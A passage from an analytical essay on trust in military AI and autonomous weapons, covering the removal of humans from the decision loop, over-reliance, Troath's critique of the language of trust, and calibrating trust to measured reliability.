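Some contractors look forward to people having a smaller role. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes weapons against drones, expects people to begin "in the loop", approving decisions, and eventually to be outside it. He argues that attacks by many drones leave only seconds to respond. This is a real reason for automation, but whether people should step back also depends on how well the weapon avoids friendly aircraft. Epirus benefits if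 armed forces decide that it avoids them well enough.

### Whether building trust leads to over-reliance

Critics warn that a programme that raises trust without teaching people to recognise errors could repeat the mistake in the Patriot crews' training. Organisational pressure may add to the problem. If commanders reward high usage, officers have to justify rejecting an AI recommendation but not accepting one.

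In *Trusting technology to wage war*, Troath (2024) draws on military documents to argue that the British, American and Australian governments use the language of trust to ease the adoption of autonomous weapons and AI. In Troath's view, discussion of how to make a system trustworthy then replaces discussion of whom the military will use it against and why.

The usual reply is that too little trust also gets people killed. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that having soldiers travel only in the lead truck of a supply convoy would put 37 per cent fewer of them at risk. An army that did not trust such trucks enough to use them would lose that benefit. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust, the Pentagon will become better at assigning blame than at winning wars, and will adopt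 little AI.

This reply justifies raising trust only after someone has measured it and found that people underrate the system. The convoy estimate also assumes that the driverless trucks work, which is what a cautious commander would want to know. An organisation can reasonably test an agent that fills in travel claims by letting people use it, because its mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. But a weapon's first serious mistake may kill someone, so the evidence that it works has to come before it is used.

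Calibration answers the first criticism better than it answers Troath's. An air force could match its operators' trust to a weapon's reliability perfectly and still use that weapon in an unjust war. Defenders can fairly respond that trust research was never meant to decide when a country should fight, which is the responsibility of legislatures, courts and commanders. Troath worries that they may neglect that responsibility if they stop debating once a weapon is well tested.
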